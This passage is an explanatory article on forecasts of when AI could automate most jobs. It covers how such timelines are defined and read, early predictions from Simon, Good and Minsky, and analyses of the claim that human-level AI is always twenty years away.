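# Predicting when AI could automate most jobs, and why it has long been said to be twenty years away

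## What a forecast of job-automating AI predicts

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), a timeline is a forecast of when AI will gain a stated ability. It may give a single date or spread probabilities over many dates. The timelines of widest public interest concern machines that could do most or all human jobs, and researchers have published them since the late 1950s. In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers a similar question. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2042, eighteen years after the survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian financial news site. That is two years less than Simon's forecast six decades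 earlier, although researchers in the same survey series had put the goal 45 years away in 2016.

The two predictions concern slightly different events, only one comes with probabilities, and neither is about the year in which anyone would lose a job. The more obvious explanation, that people who forecast AI are bad at it, may also be true.

### Able to do the work, doing the work, and fewer jobs

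Someone who predicts that "AI will automate most jobs by 2040" may mean that AI will be able to do the work by then, that employers will be using it for the work, or that fewer people will hold those jobs. These three changes can happen many years apart.

A hypothetical country employs 40,000 warranty assessors, who read repair claims, ask customers for photographs, decide who pays, and take calls from customers who dislike the decision. In 2029 a laboratory demonstrates a system that does all of this better than the assessors and for less money. Nobody loses a job that year. Manufacturers have to wait for contracts to expire and replace old databases, and the regulator wants a named person behind every refusal, so software doesn't handle half of all claims until 2036. By then claims cost so little to process that manufacturers sell longer warranties, and the number of claims has doubled.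 People therefore handle as many claims as before, and the country still has 40,000 assessors. In 2044 software handles 90% of claims, which leaves a fifth of the original workload for people, enough to employ 8,000 assessors.

Three forecasters who had said 2029, 2036 and 2044 could each claim to have called the automation of warranty assessing correctly. (The numbers are made up, and nothing guarantees the order either. An employer who expects such a system might stop hiring before it works.)

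Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between capability, deployment and the transformation of society in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Few forecasters date each separately, but the blogger Scott Alexander gives separate forecasts for capability and deployment in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He then forecasts the "diffusion gap", the further time until AI does half of knowledge work, with a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Adding his two medians gives about 2044, although the sum of two medians is not necessarily the median of the total. These forecasts do not cover how many knowledge workers would still have jobs.

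In *The AI expectations gap*, a survey published by the AI company Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic's own staff what they expected AI to be able to do and how they expected it to affect employment. Only 5% of US workers thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now, but over half of Anthropic's staff thought so. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the staff and the public seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect jobs. Their agreement about the effect on jobs is not evidence that they are right.

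### Four targets

Most of the well-known forecasts date capability. They differ over how much of it has to arrive.

The AI Impacts surveys ask respondents when two milestones will arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the wording used in the 2023 round. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines "could be built" to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, the surveyors tell respondents to set aside work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

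Respondents were told to ignore deployment when forecasting FAOL, but Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. The mistake is understandable, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy in which nobody works. A deployment lag would also explain why researchers in the December 2024 survey put FAOL at 2098, 56 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues, who found a gap of more than sixty years in each earlier round, say they do not know what accounts for it.

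Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking work. The Forecasting Research Institute needed a more precise definition to ask its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) about AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system can meet this definition even if it costs up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

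The automated coder, a concept from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is much narrower. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it has arrived once the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would rather lose its human software engineers than give up all use of AI for coding. The engineers could still be useful at that point, and the company might keep them, since the choice is hypothetical.

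| Target | Physical work | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Included | Below human workers | "Better" than workers; no error rate |
| FAOL | Included | Below human workers | "Better" than workers; no error rate |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Excluded | Up to five times human labor | Above the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks; no error rate |
| Automated coder | Excluded | No figure; part of the company's choice | No figure; part of the company's choice |

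The missing error rates matter. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government catalogue of occupations. They project that, if recent trends persist, AI will complete most such tasks by 2030 with 88% to 97% success, at a minimally sufficient quality. Even at those rates, AI could often fail at a job made up of several tasks. If a job strings ten of them together and failures are independent, the chance of completing all ten is about 28% at the low end (0.88^10) and 74% at the high end (0.97^10), so someone would still have to check the work. Whether AI has become "better than human workers" at that job also depends on how often people fail at it and on who catches the mistakes.

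### Reading the probabilities

A careful timeline is a probability distribution over years. Newspapers usually quote the median, which is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The median doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks much earlier or later dates are.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues each gave three dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
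|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's 10% and 50% dates are less than three years apart, but his 90% date is another forty years later. Timelines are often skewed like this because an event can't arrive earlier than now but can be delayed almost indefinitely. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's 10% dates differ by five months and their 90% dates by four decades, so they disagree mostly about what happens if the automated coder doesn't come soon. Someone who has to prepare for early arrival could use either forecast and do much the same thing.

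When a forecast has a long tail of later years, the most likely year comes before the median, and people confuse the two. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. When the group later published longer timelines, the newspaper presented this as a delay. But the same article quotes Kokotajlo's post on X explaining the revision, in which he wrote, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", and added that they were now a bit longer still.

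One way to keep readers from taking a forecast as a fixed date is to give two years, each with its probability. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends saying, roughly, that researchers think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and likely (80%) that it will be by 2103.

Many forecasts also carry conditions, which can change the numbers considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and an 80% chance that it does arrive before 2100. (Strictly, the question is when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is built.) Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The conditional chance reaches 75% in 2065, which gives an unconditional chance of 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%,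 so the unconditional chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. These estimates are rough, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

Other conditions concern what people do in the meantime. The HLMI question has respondents assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", an assumption the FAOL question does not include. Lifland and colleagues made their August forecasts conditional on AI companies going as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, again assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they called for one in the same post. Such a slowdown would push the dates back, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes about all such timelines in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The forecast's condition would then be unmet, so nobody could score it as right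 or wrong.

When a forecast's conditions hold but its median year passes without the event, the forecaster had considered that outcome as likely as not. How much trust the forecaster should lose depends on what others predicted. Suppose three people gave an event a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and an onlooker trusted them equally. If it hasn't happened by then, Bayes' rule reweights each forecaster by the probability they gave to that outcome, which was 10%, 50% and 90%. Their shares of the onlooker's trust become about 7%, 33% and 60%. The forecaster whose median was 2030 keeps a one-third share, but would have lost trust if compared only with the one who gave the event a 10% chance. Missing the 90% year is far more damaging, and a flat date without probabilities, such as Simon's, fails if the event hasn't happened by then.

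If a forecaster's probabilities are well judged, about half of the events they forecast should not have happened by their median dates. Ten misses out of ten on unrelated events would occur only about once in a thousand times, so a long run of misses would suggest poor judgment. But dozens of forecasts of human-level AI all concern the same event, so their failures are closer to one miss than to dozens. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of forecasts whose dates have passed among the field's main weaknesses.

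The date of a forecast also matters. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. This was partly because measured progress was faster and partly because he had relaxed his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three years, and he now thought one-year tasks would be enough. By November the group forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

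In April and May, by contrast, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (a 25% chance if it arrives this century, times an 80% chance that it does). Both forecasts concern capability and leave out physical work, so definitions can't explain much of the gap between this figure and the last one. The months between the forecasts and differences in method may each explain some of it.

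### The methods in use

Surveys collect probabilities from people who publish AI research. Forecasting panels and prediction markets collect them from people whose past forecasts have been scored or who have money at stake. Compute-based models estimate how much processing power human-level AI would need and when developers will be able to afford it. Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Models of AI-driven research add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. Job-task tests, like those of Mertens and colleagues, have AI attempt tasks from real occupations, and people who know the work grade the results.

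## What AI researchers predicted from the 1950s to the 1980s

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). In August 1955, John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and three colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months on the subject the following summer. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

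The four proposers of the Dartmouth workshop claimed that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of the listed problems in one summer, not that it could build a thinking machine in that time. The workshop still disappointed McCarthy, who said in 2006 that AI had turned out to be harder than they thought. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) includes his remark. For that study, Luke Muehlhauser, working for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced many early forecasts back to their original texts. In *AI prediction case study 1*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013) found little sign of overconfidence in the full proposal, but they still count its predictions as badly wrong because every task on the list proved much harder than the proposers expected.

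### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Operations researchers used mathematics to plan things like production schedules. Simon told them that computers would soon also handle problems that had no formula and that executives solved by judgment.

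Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs. Simon's most sweeping claim had no date by which it could be checked. He said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that they would be able to handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future".

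The mathematician Richard Bellman complained in the same journal that such statements were magnificent but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell answered that they wanted intellectual leaders to pay attention to developments "only a decade off". Garvey (2018) argues in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that the predictions did get attention and helped persuade ARPA, the US military's new research agency, to fund AI generously for the next decade. He also thinks they added to the period's fear of mass unemployment. A US Labor Department bibliography on automation listed more than 800 publications from 1956 to 1963.

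In 1967 the world chess champion was still human. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, so the chess prediction took four times as long to come true as Simon had allowed. According to Garvey, the machines that were supposed to think, learn and create still did not exist by the start of the 1970s. Simon defended his predictions in an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying that he would make them again in an equivalent position. That is a fair description of the chess prediction if we judge only its direction and ignore the thirty-year error in its date.

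### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's 1960 forecast of machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" is the most quoted, usually as a single sentence. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates it to 1965 and says Simon was "wrong of course". Muehlhauser found the sentence in a 1960 text, within a passage about which jobs people would still have in 1980.

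Simon's answer there rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker or machine should do the work that means giving up the least other output. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or clean 2 rooms, and a person can process 5 invoices or clean 1 room. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up processing 50 invoices for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only 5. As long as machine time is scarce, an employer does best to have the person clean the rooms.

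Simon expected machines to become technically capable of everything, but he still expected people to have jobs. He thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work in rough surroundings, including some manual labor and operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of unscripted problem-solving and face-to-face services. He expected people to do somewhat less of an organization's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that does it.

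Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. He has a point, because HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task, and Simon claimed only that they would be able to do the work. But people can keep a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything, so the passage doesn't rule out HLMI either. The technical claim was wrong on either reading, since the machines of 1980 could not do most human work. Simon's guess about employment was much more accurate. For example, people still drove earth-movers in 1980.

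### Good's four dates

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, published at least four estimates between 1959 and 1970, which makes him the best example from this period of how one person's forecast changed.

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that "a really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years. He noted that the human cortex has billions of neurons and took evolution a very long time to produce, but also that electronic parts might be a million times faster than neurons within ten years and that engineers can select designs intelligently, while evolution is blind and wasteful. He thought that once a good enough machine existed, people could have it design a better one, leading to an "explosion" after which nobody would need to work.

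Good's twenty-year estimate applied only if an artificial brain was built within a hundred years, which he considered "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he put the chance of that at, say, 70%, and twenty years was his median in that case, then he thought there was only about a 35% chance of an artificial brain by 1979.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the hard part of reaching human-level AI would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Progressing from there to a human baby would take many times the expense, and to the baby Newton a little more. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He introduced the date with "for what it is worth" and added that machine intelligence might reach a limit. In that case, machines would be "fantastically useful"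 for finding information, and would translate languages and write poetry at great speed without much inspiration.

By 1965, when Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the target was a machine that could far surpass any human's intellectual activities. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He seems to have already dropped his estimate of 1978, because he wrote that large grants for further work would probably follow from what people and computers achieved together by about 1980. Muehlhauser reports that Good changed his estimate to "c. 1994 ± 10" in 1970.

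| Published | What Good expected | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979 (1972 to 1989), if within a century | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine with Newton's potential, then an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 |

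All four dates passed without the predicted machine being built. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good's central date moved sixteen years later. Part of that shift may be due to a change in what he was predicting, since an artificial brain can be really useful without surpassing every human thinker.

### Minsky and the *Life* article

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, made two forecasts whose authenticity nobody disputes. Muehlhauser quotes him in 1961, when he was 33: "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He said only that they "may", and he died in 2016 without seeing it happen. In 1967 he was far more definite. He wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain out of machines' reach, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is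 25 to 30 years, that meant between 1992 and 1997. By then a computer could beat the world chess champion, but the wider problem remained unsolved.

The forecast that made Minsky notorious appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, in a feature by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that it would take "from three to eight years" to build a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, one that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this was a little wishful and asked for fifteen years.

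Minsky denied having said it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". His colleagues also had complaints, which Muehlhauser collected from histories of the field. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the laboratory was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything, yet Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office. Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach wrote that the robot was ready to roam the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

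Because the reporter was so unreliable and the denial was prompt, the "three to eight years" shouldn't count as a forecast by Minsky. His later account should also be treated with some caution. He said he had been a realist who shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for McCarthy saying anything similar dates from 1977, and the earliest for Minsky endorsing it dates from 1981. That view is also hard to reconcile with Minsky's prediction that the problem would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

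Researchers have also exaggerated old predictions. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in a trade-magazine column, Brooks (1988), *AI: great expectations*, that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that computer programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would talk to neural networks in English. Commenting on the column 37 years later, Brooks went back to the paper he had in mind, by Bernard Widrow. Widrow had described a planned machine of perhaps thirty artificial neurons and hoped that people would teach such computers in "the language of men". Brooks had added the English and the deadline himself, and he admitted overstating the claim.

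### Why the founders expected quick progress

Even without the misquotations, researchers were very optimistic, and much of their optimism came from programs that worked. In the 1957 talk, Simon could point to one that learned to tell two letters of the alphabet apart, one that designed small electric motors to a customer's specification, and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". A computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and the program that Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written found proofs of mathematical theorems. Simon warned the audience that there were still very few successful examples.

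Each of these programs worked in a small world that its programmers had already described completely. A checkers program, for example, has rules for every piece that can appear on the board. The founders mistakenly treated success in such a world as a first step toward solving the general case. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell spent much of the rest of his career working on the inflexibilities that kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

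Chess mattered so much because many of AI's founders believed that playing great chess relied on the same principles as all intelligent behavior. Muehlhauser quotes a remark from a 1983 history that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. Good saw part of the difficulty in advance. He pointed out that a computer could beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which would be "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the back row of pieces before each game so that memorized openings would be useless.

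The founders also judged how hard a task would be for computers by how hard it was for people, which was reasonable in 1955. Computers could already do mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and Armstrong and colleagues note that there was no particular reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. Researchers had not yet learned that seeing and moving, which people find easy, can demand far more computation than formal reasoning. McCarthy and his fellow proposers also thought hardware was a smaller obstacle than writing programs good enough to exploit the machines they had, although the IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had a memory of 73,728 bits (about nine kilobytes).

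Many well-informed people doubted the optimistic predictions. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet on what an IBM computer might eventually do, and John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the whole approach in 1965. Muehlhauser, who quotes all three, thinks that forty hours of study at the time would probably have brought him closer to Shannon and Pierce than to Simon and Minsky. He also notes that most early AI publications contain no forecast of human-level AI. Skeptics had less reason to write one, so the famous predictions may overstate how hopeful the field was.

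### The reversals of 1966 and 1973

Machine translation was the first field to lose funding. In 1966 an advisory committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that no computer had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then canceled all its funding for translation projects. Shannon had identified the obstacle three years earlier, when he wrote that a first-rate translator would need some notion of what the text means and that this next step was "a rather formidable one".

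In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, criticized the field in a review requested by Britain's Science Research Council. He attributed much of the disappointment with AI research to combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies with each added step. Suppose a program searches for a sequence of actions that solves a problem, with ten options at each step, and can check a million sequences a second. It can check all 10^5 five-step sequences in a tenth of a second, but it needs nearly three hours for ten steps and about three million years for the 10^20 sequences of twenty steps. A computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time.

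The founders already knew about this problem. McCarthy and colleagues had called it inefficient to try all possible answers in order, and Simon and Newell proposed using heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising options. If good heuristics cut the ten options at each step to three, the twenty-step search takes about an hour. But a forty-step search still takes some 385,000 years, so heuristics only delay the explosion. A program can therefore look impressive on a small problem and be useless on one several times longer. Lighthill's argument doesn't show that human-level AI is impossible, since people somehow solve long problems, but it does show why success on short problems was poor evidence about when AI would arrive.

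After the report, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, and ARPA was also cutting back. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, blamed "a web of increasing exaggeration". He said researchers who had delivered less than they promised felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. He also said some contracts worth two million dollars a year shrank to almost nothing. Historians disagree about how severe the slump was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because hopes for practical applications kept total funding up. But the histories Muehlhauser read agree that most researchers had realized by the early to mid 1970s how hard human-level AI would be.

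### Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation

The applications Nilsson had in mind were mostly expert systems. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, gave up on general problem-solving and had programmers interview specialists in a single field and write down the specialists' knowledge as rules. A rule might be that an order with a certain disk drive also needs a certain cable. If the subject is narrow enough and there are enough rules, the program has few options to search and avoids the combinatorial explosion.

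Expert systems made money in the 1980s. One called R1, which checked and completed computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and another 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions over the decade, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

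In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million plan to build a new kind of computer and AI software for it. Feigenbaum praised the plan in a speech in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In Garvey's view, AI researchers had lost the credibility to make promises, so Feigenbaum deliberately presented AI as a threat, even though the Japanese plans included no commercial products. The United States responded with a billion-dollar military computing program and an industry consortium. European governments committed $1.5 billion over five years, and Britain, which had cut its AI research after the Lighthill report, spent $500 million.

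Brooks described the bust in March 1988, writing that expert systems had been mildly successful in industry but were "extremely brittle" when conditions fell outside the narrow range their rules covered. Broadening the rules, he added, was proving frustratingly difficult. The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s, having built parallel computers that had few users.

Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mainly about narrow systems that companies could sell, rather than human-level AI. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with talk of "genuine intelligence" and an AI breakthrough, but the rest of it dealt with how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel discussion, held near the peak of the boom, at which senior scientists urged their colleagues not to overclaim again.

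The evidence is mixed on whether the AI boom of the 1980s revived the early predictions. When the AI scientist Joseph Weizenbaum reviewed Feigenbaum's book on the Japanese project in 1983, he thought its claims for the new machines were nearly the same as those Simon and Newell had made 25 years earlier. But ambitious claims about intelligent computers don't amount to predicting a date for human-level AI, and few experts after about 1973 seem to have discussed it even as a medium-term possibility. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take five to 500 years.

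The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser checked contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Two are by Moravec and one is by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolate computing power without relying on expert systems. The collection is incomplete, and Muehlhauser expected more searching to turn up others. But if experts had been promising human-level AI in twenty years throughout the 1970s and 1980s, the collection should contain far more than three such predictions.

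## Whether predictions really cluster twenty years ahead

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, contractors for the Singularity Institute, compiled the first version of the collection that Muehlhauser checked. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a small organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Wang and Potter searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used the collection to test the popular sayings that human-level AI is always about twenty years away and that people predict it will arrive just before they die.

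Only 95 of the 257 predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities. The rest included claims that AI was impossible and guesses about what would happen if someone built it.

### Turning statements into dates

People had phrased their predictions in many ways, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median answer to a survey. Some predictions were only for a weaker or a superhuman kind of AI. He didn't adjust those dates because the list had about as many of one kind as the other.

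The rules still left room for guesswork. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later reanalysis, gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's method could put them fifty years apart, by treating the second statement as a range that starts today. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, published the spreadsheet and encouraged readers to make their own estimates. (It includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.)

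No rule could correct for people predicting different things. Grace (2015) wrote in *Update on all the AI predictions* that some predictors used "human-level AI" to mean a near-perfect replica of a person, while others meant software that could undercut a human worker. Some required it to be conscious or write poetry. She also looked for the reasoning behind the dates and found little, so she suspected that most were closer to gut reactions than careful models.

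### The cluster at 16 to 25 years

Armstrong and Sotala counted the years between each of 95 predictions and the date it gave for AI. The gap was 16 to 25 years in 34 of them (36%), which they reported was the most common range. This included 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). They called the expert figure only "weak evidence" that experts prefer this range.

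The saying fits about a third of the published predictions. The others were spread widely. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions were for dates after 2100.

Armstrong also seems to have chosen the limits of the window after looking at the data. In *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post from August 2012, he wrote that the predictions didn't quite fit the usual stereotype of 20 to 30 years but would fit one of 15 to 25. He had already suspected that the true figure would be shorter than 30, but someone who can move a ten-year window along a graph will usually find a peak for it to cover. Rounding may account for some of this peak, since a person who vaguely expects AI in a couple of decades will say "twenty years".

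The cynical explanation is that people predict AI in twenty years because that is soon enough to make their work sound important, but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The counts can't show whether this is their motive, because someone who sincerely expected AI in twenty years would give the same answer.

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The waits in these failed predictions looked much like those in the others, and they inferred that newer predictions might contain the same errors. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 42 years ahead, so the failed predictions were bound to have fairly short waits.

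### Predicting AI just before one's own death

In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) proposed the Maes-Garreau law, that most favorable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. He named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk, Maes had plotted when various people expected to be able to copy their minds into a computer. The dates matched the years they would turn seventy, so copying would become possible just in time to save them from dying.

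Maes didn't keep her data, so Kelly, an editor at the magazine *Wired*, collected predictions of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI would make the future impossible to imagine. Half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. That assumption is generous, so the result only weakly supports the law.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's likely year of death for 55 of the predictions in their collection. Only 12 of these (22%) gave a date within five years of it. AI Impacts also tested whether people predict AI for near the end of their lives, by comparing their ages with how long they expected to wait. If everyone predicted AI for the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would expect to wait 50 years and a 70-year-old 10 years, and the correlation between age and wait would be -1. The actual correlation was -0.017, which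 is close to zero.

These results count against the idea that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their lives. They don't rule out Kelly's looser version, because a 30-year-old who expects AI in twenty years also expects to live to see it. AI Impacts thinks the law could still hold for mind uploading, which, unlike human-level AI, might directly save the predictor from death.

### The spreadsheet error

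Armstrong and Sotala had also concluded that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, which they took as a strong hint that both groups were guessing in similar ways. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. It did have a column for how each person arrived at their prediction, and one of its eight possible entries was "expert authority". This label seems to have meant either that an expert had given an opinion without reasons or that a non-expert had relied on experts. It was attached to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts.

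An expert who explained their reasoning therefore counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec, Brooks and two others appeared in both groups. The expert group included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey. People who appeared in both groups accounted for only a little over 10% of the data. Grace thought the label was fairly closely related to real expertise, but not closely enough for the comparison to reveal much about experts.

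In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction. A misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what his coding of the data meant had led to the false conclusion. He still held that AI experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive, because they disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychologists have found that people rarely develop expertise at this kind of task. None of these reasons depends on the mislabeled column.

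The disagreement is good evidence that expert forecasts are poor, because if two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one must be far off. Psychological research has found that people get better at judgments they make repeatedly and that soon prove right or wrong, such as forecasts of tomorrow's weather. Nobody has had that kind of feedback about the arrival of human-level AI, so practice doesn't help. The lack of feedback is a reason to expect poor forecasts, but it doesn't show how poor they are.

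The twenty-year cluster also survives the correction, since 34 of the 95 predictions fall in the window whoever made them. But the cluster is not equally strong in every group. Armstrong sorted an edited version of the data by the predictors' fields, and Grace published the results:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
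| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong saw a clear tendency to predict 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, although he called the data "incredibly sparse". The 54% for AGI researchers, for example, is about seven predictions out of 13. This window is also fifteen years wide rather than ten. Among the other AI researchers, the tendency is hard to see, since nearly as many predicted a wait of more than 75 years as predicted one of 10 to 25.

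### Whose predictions ended up in the collection

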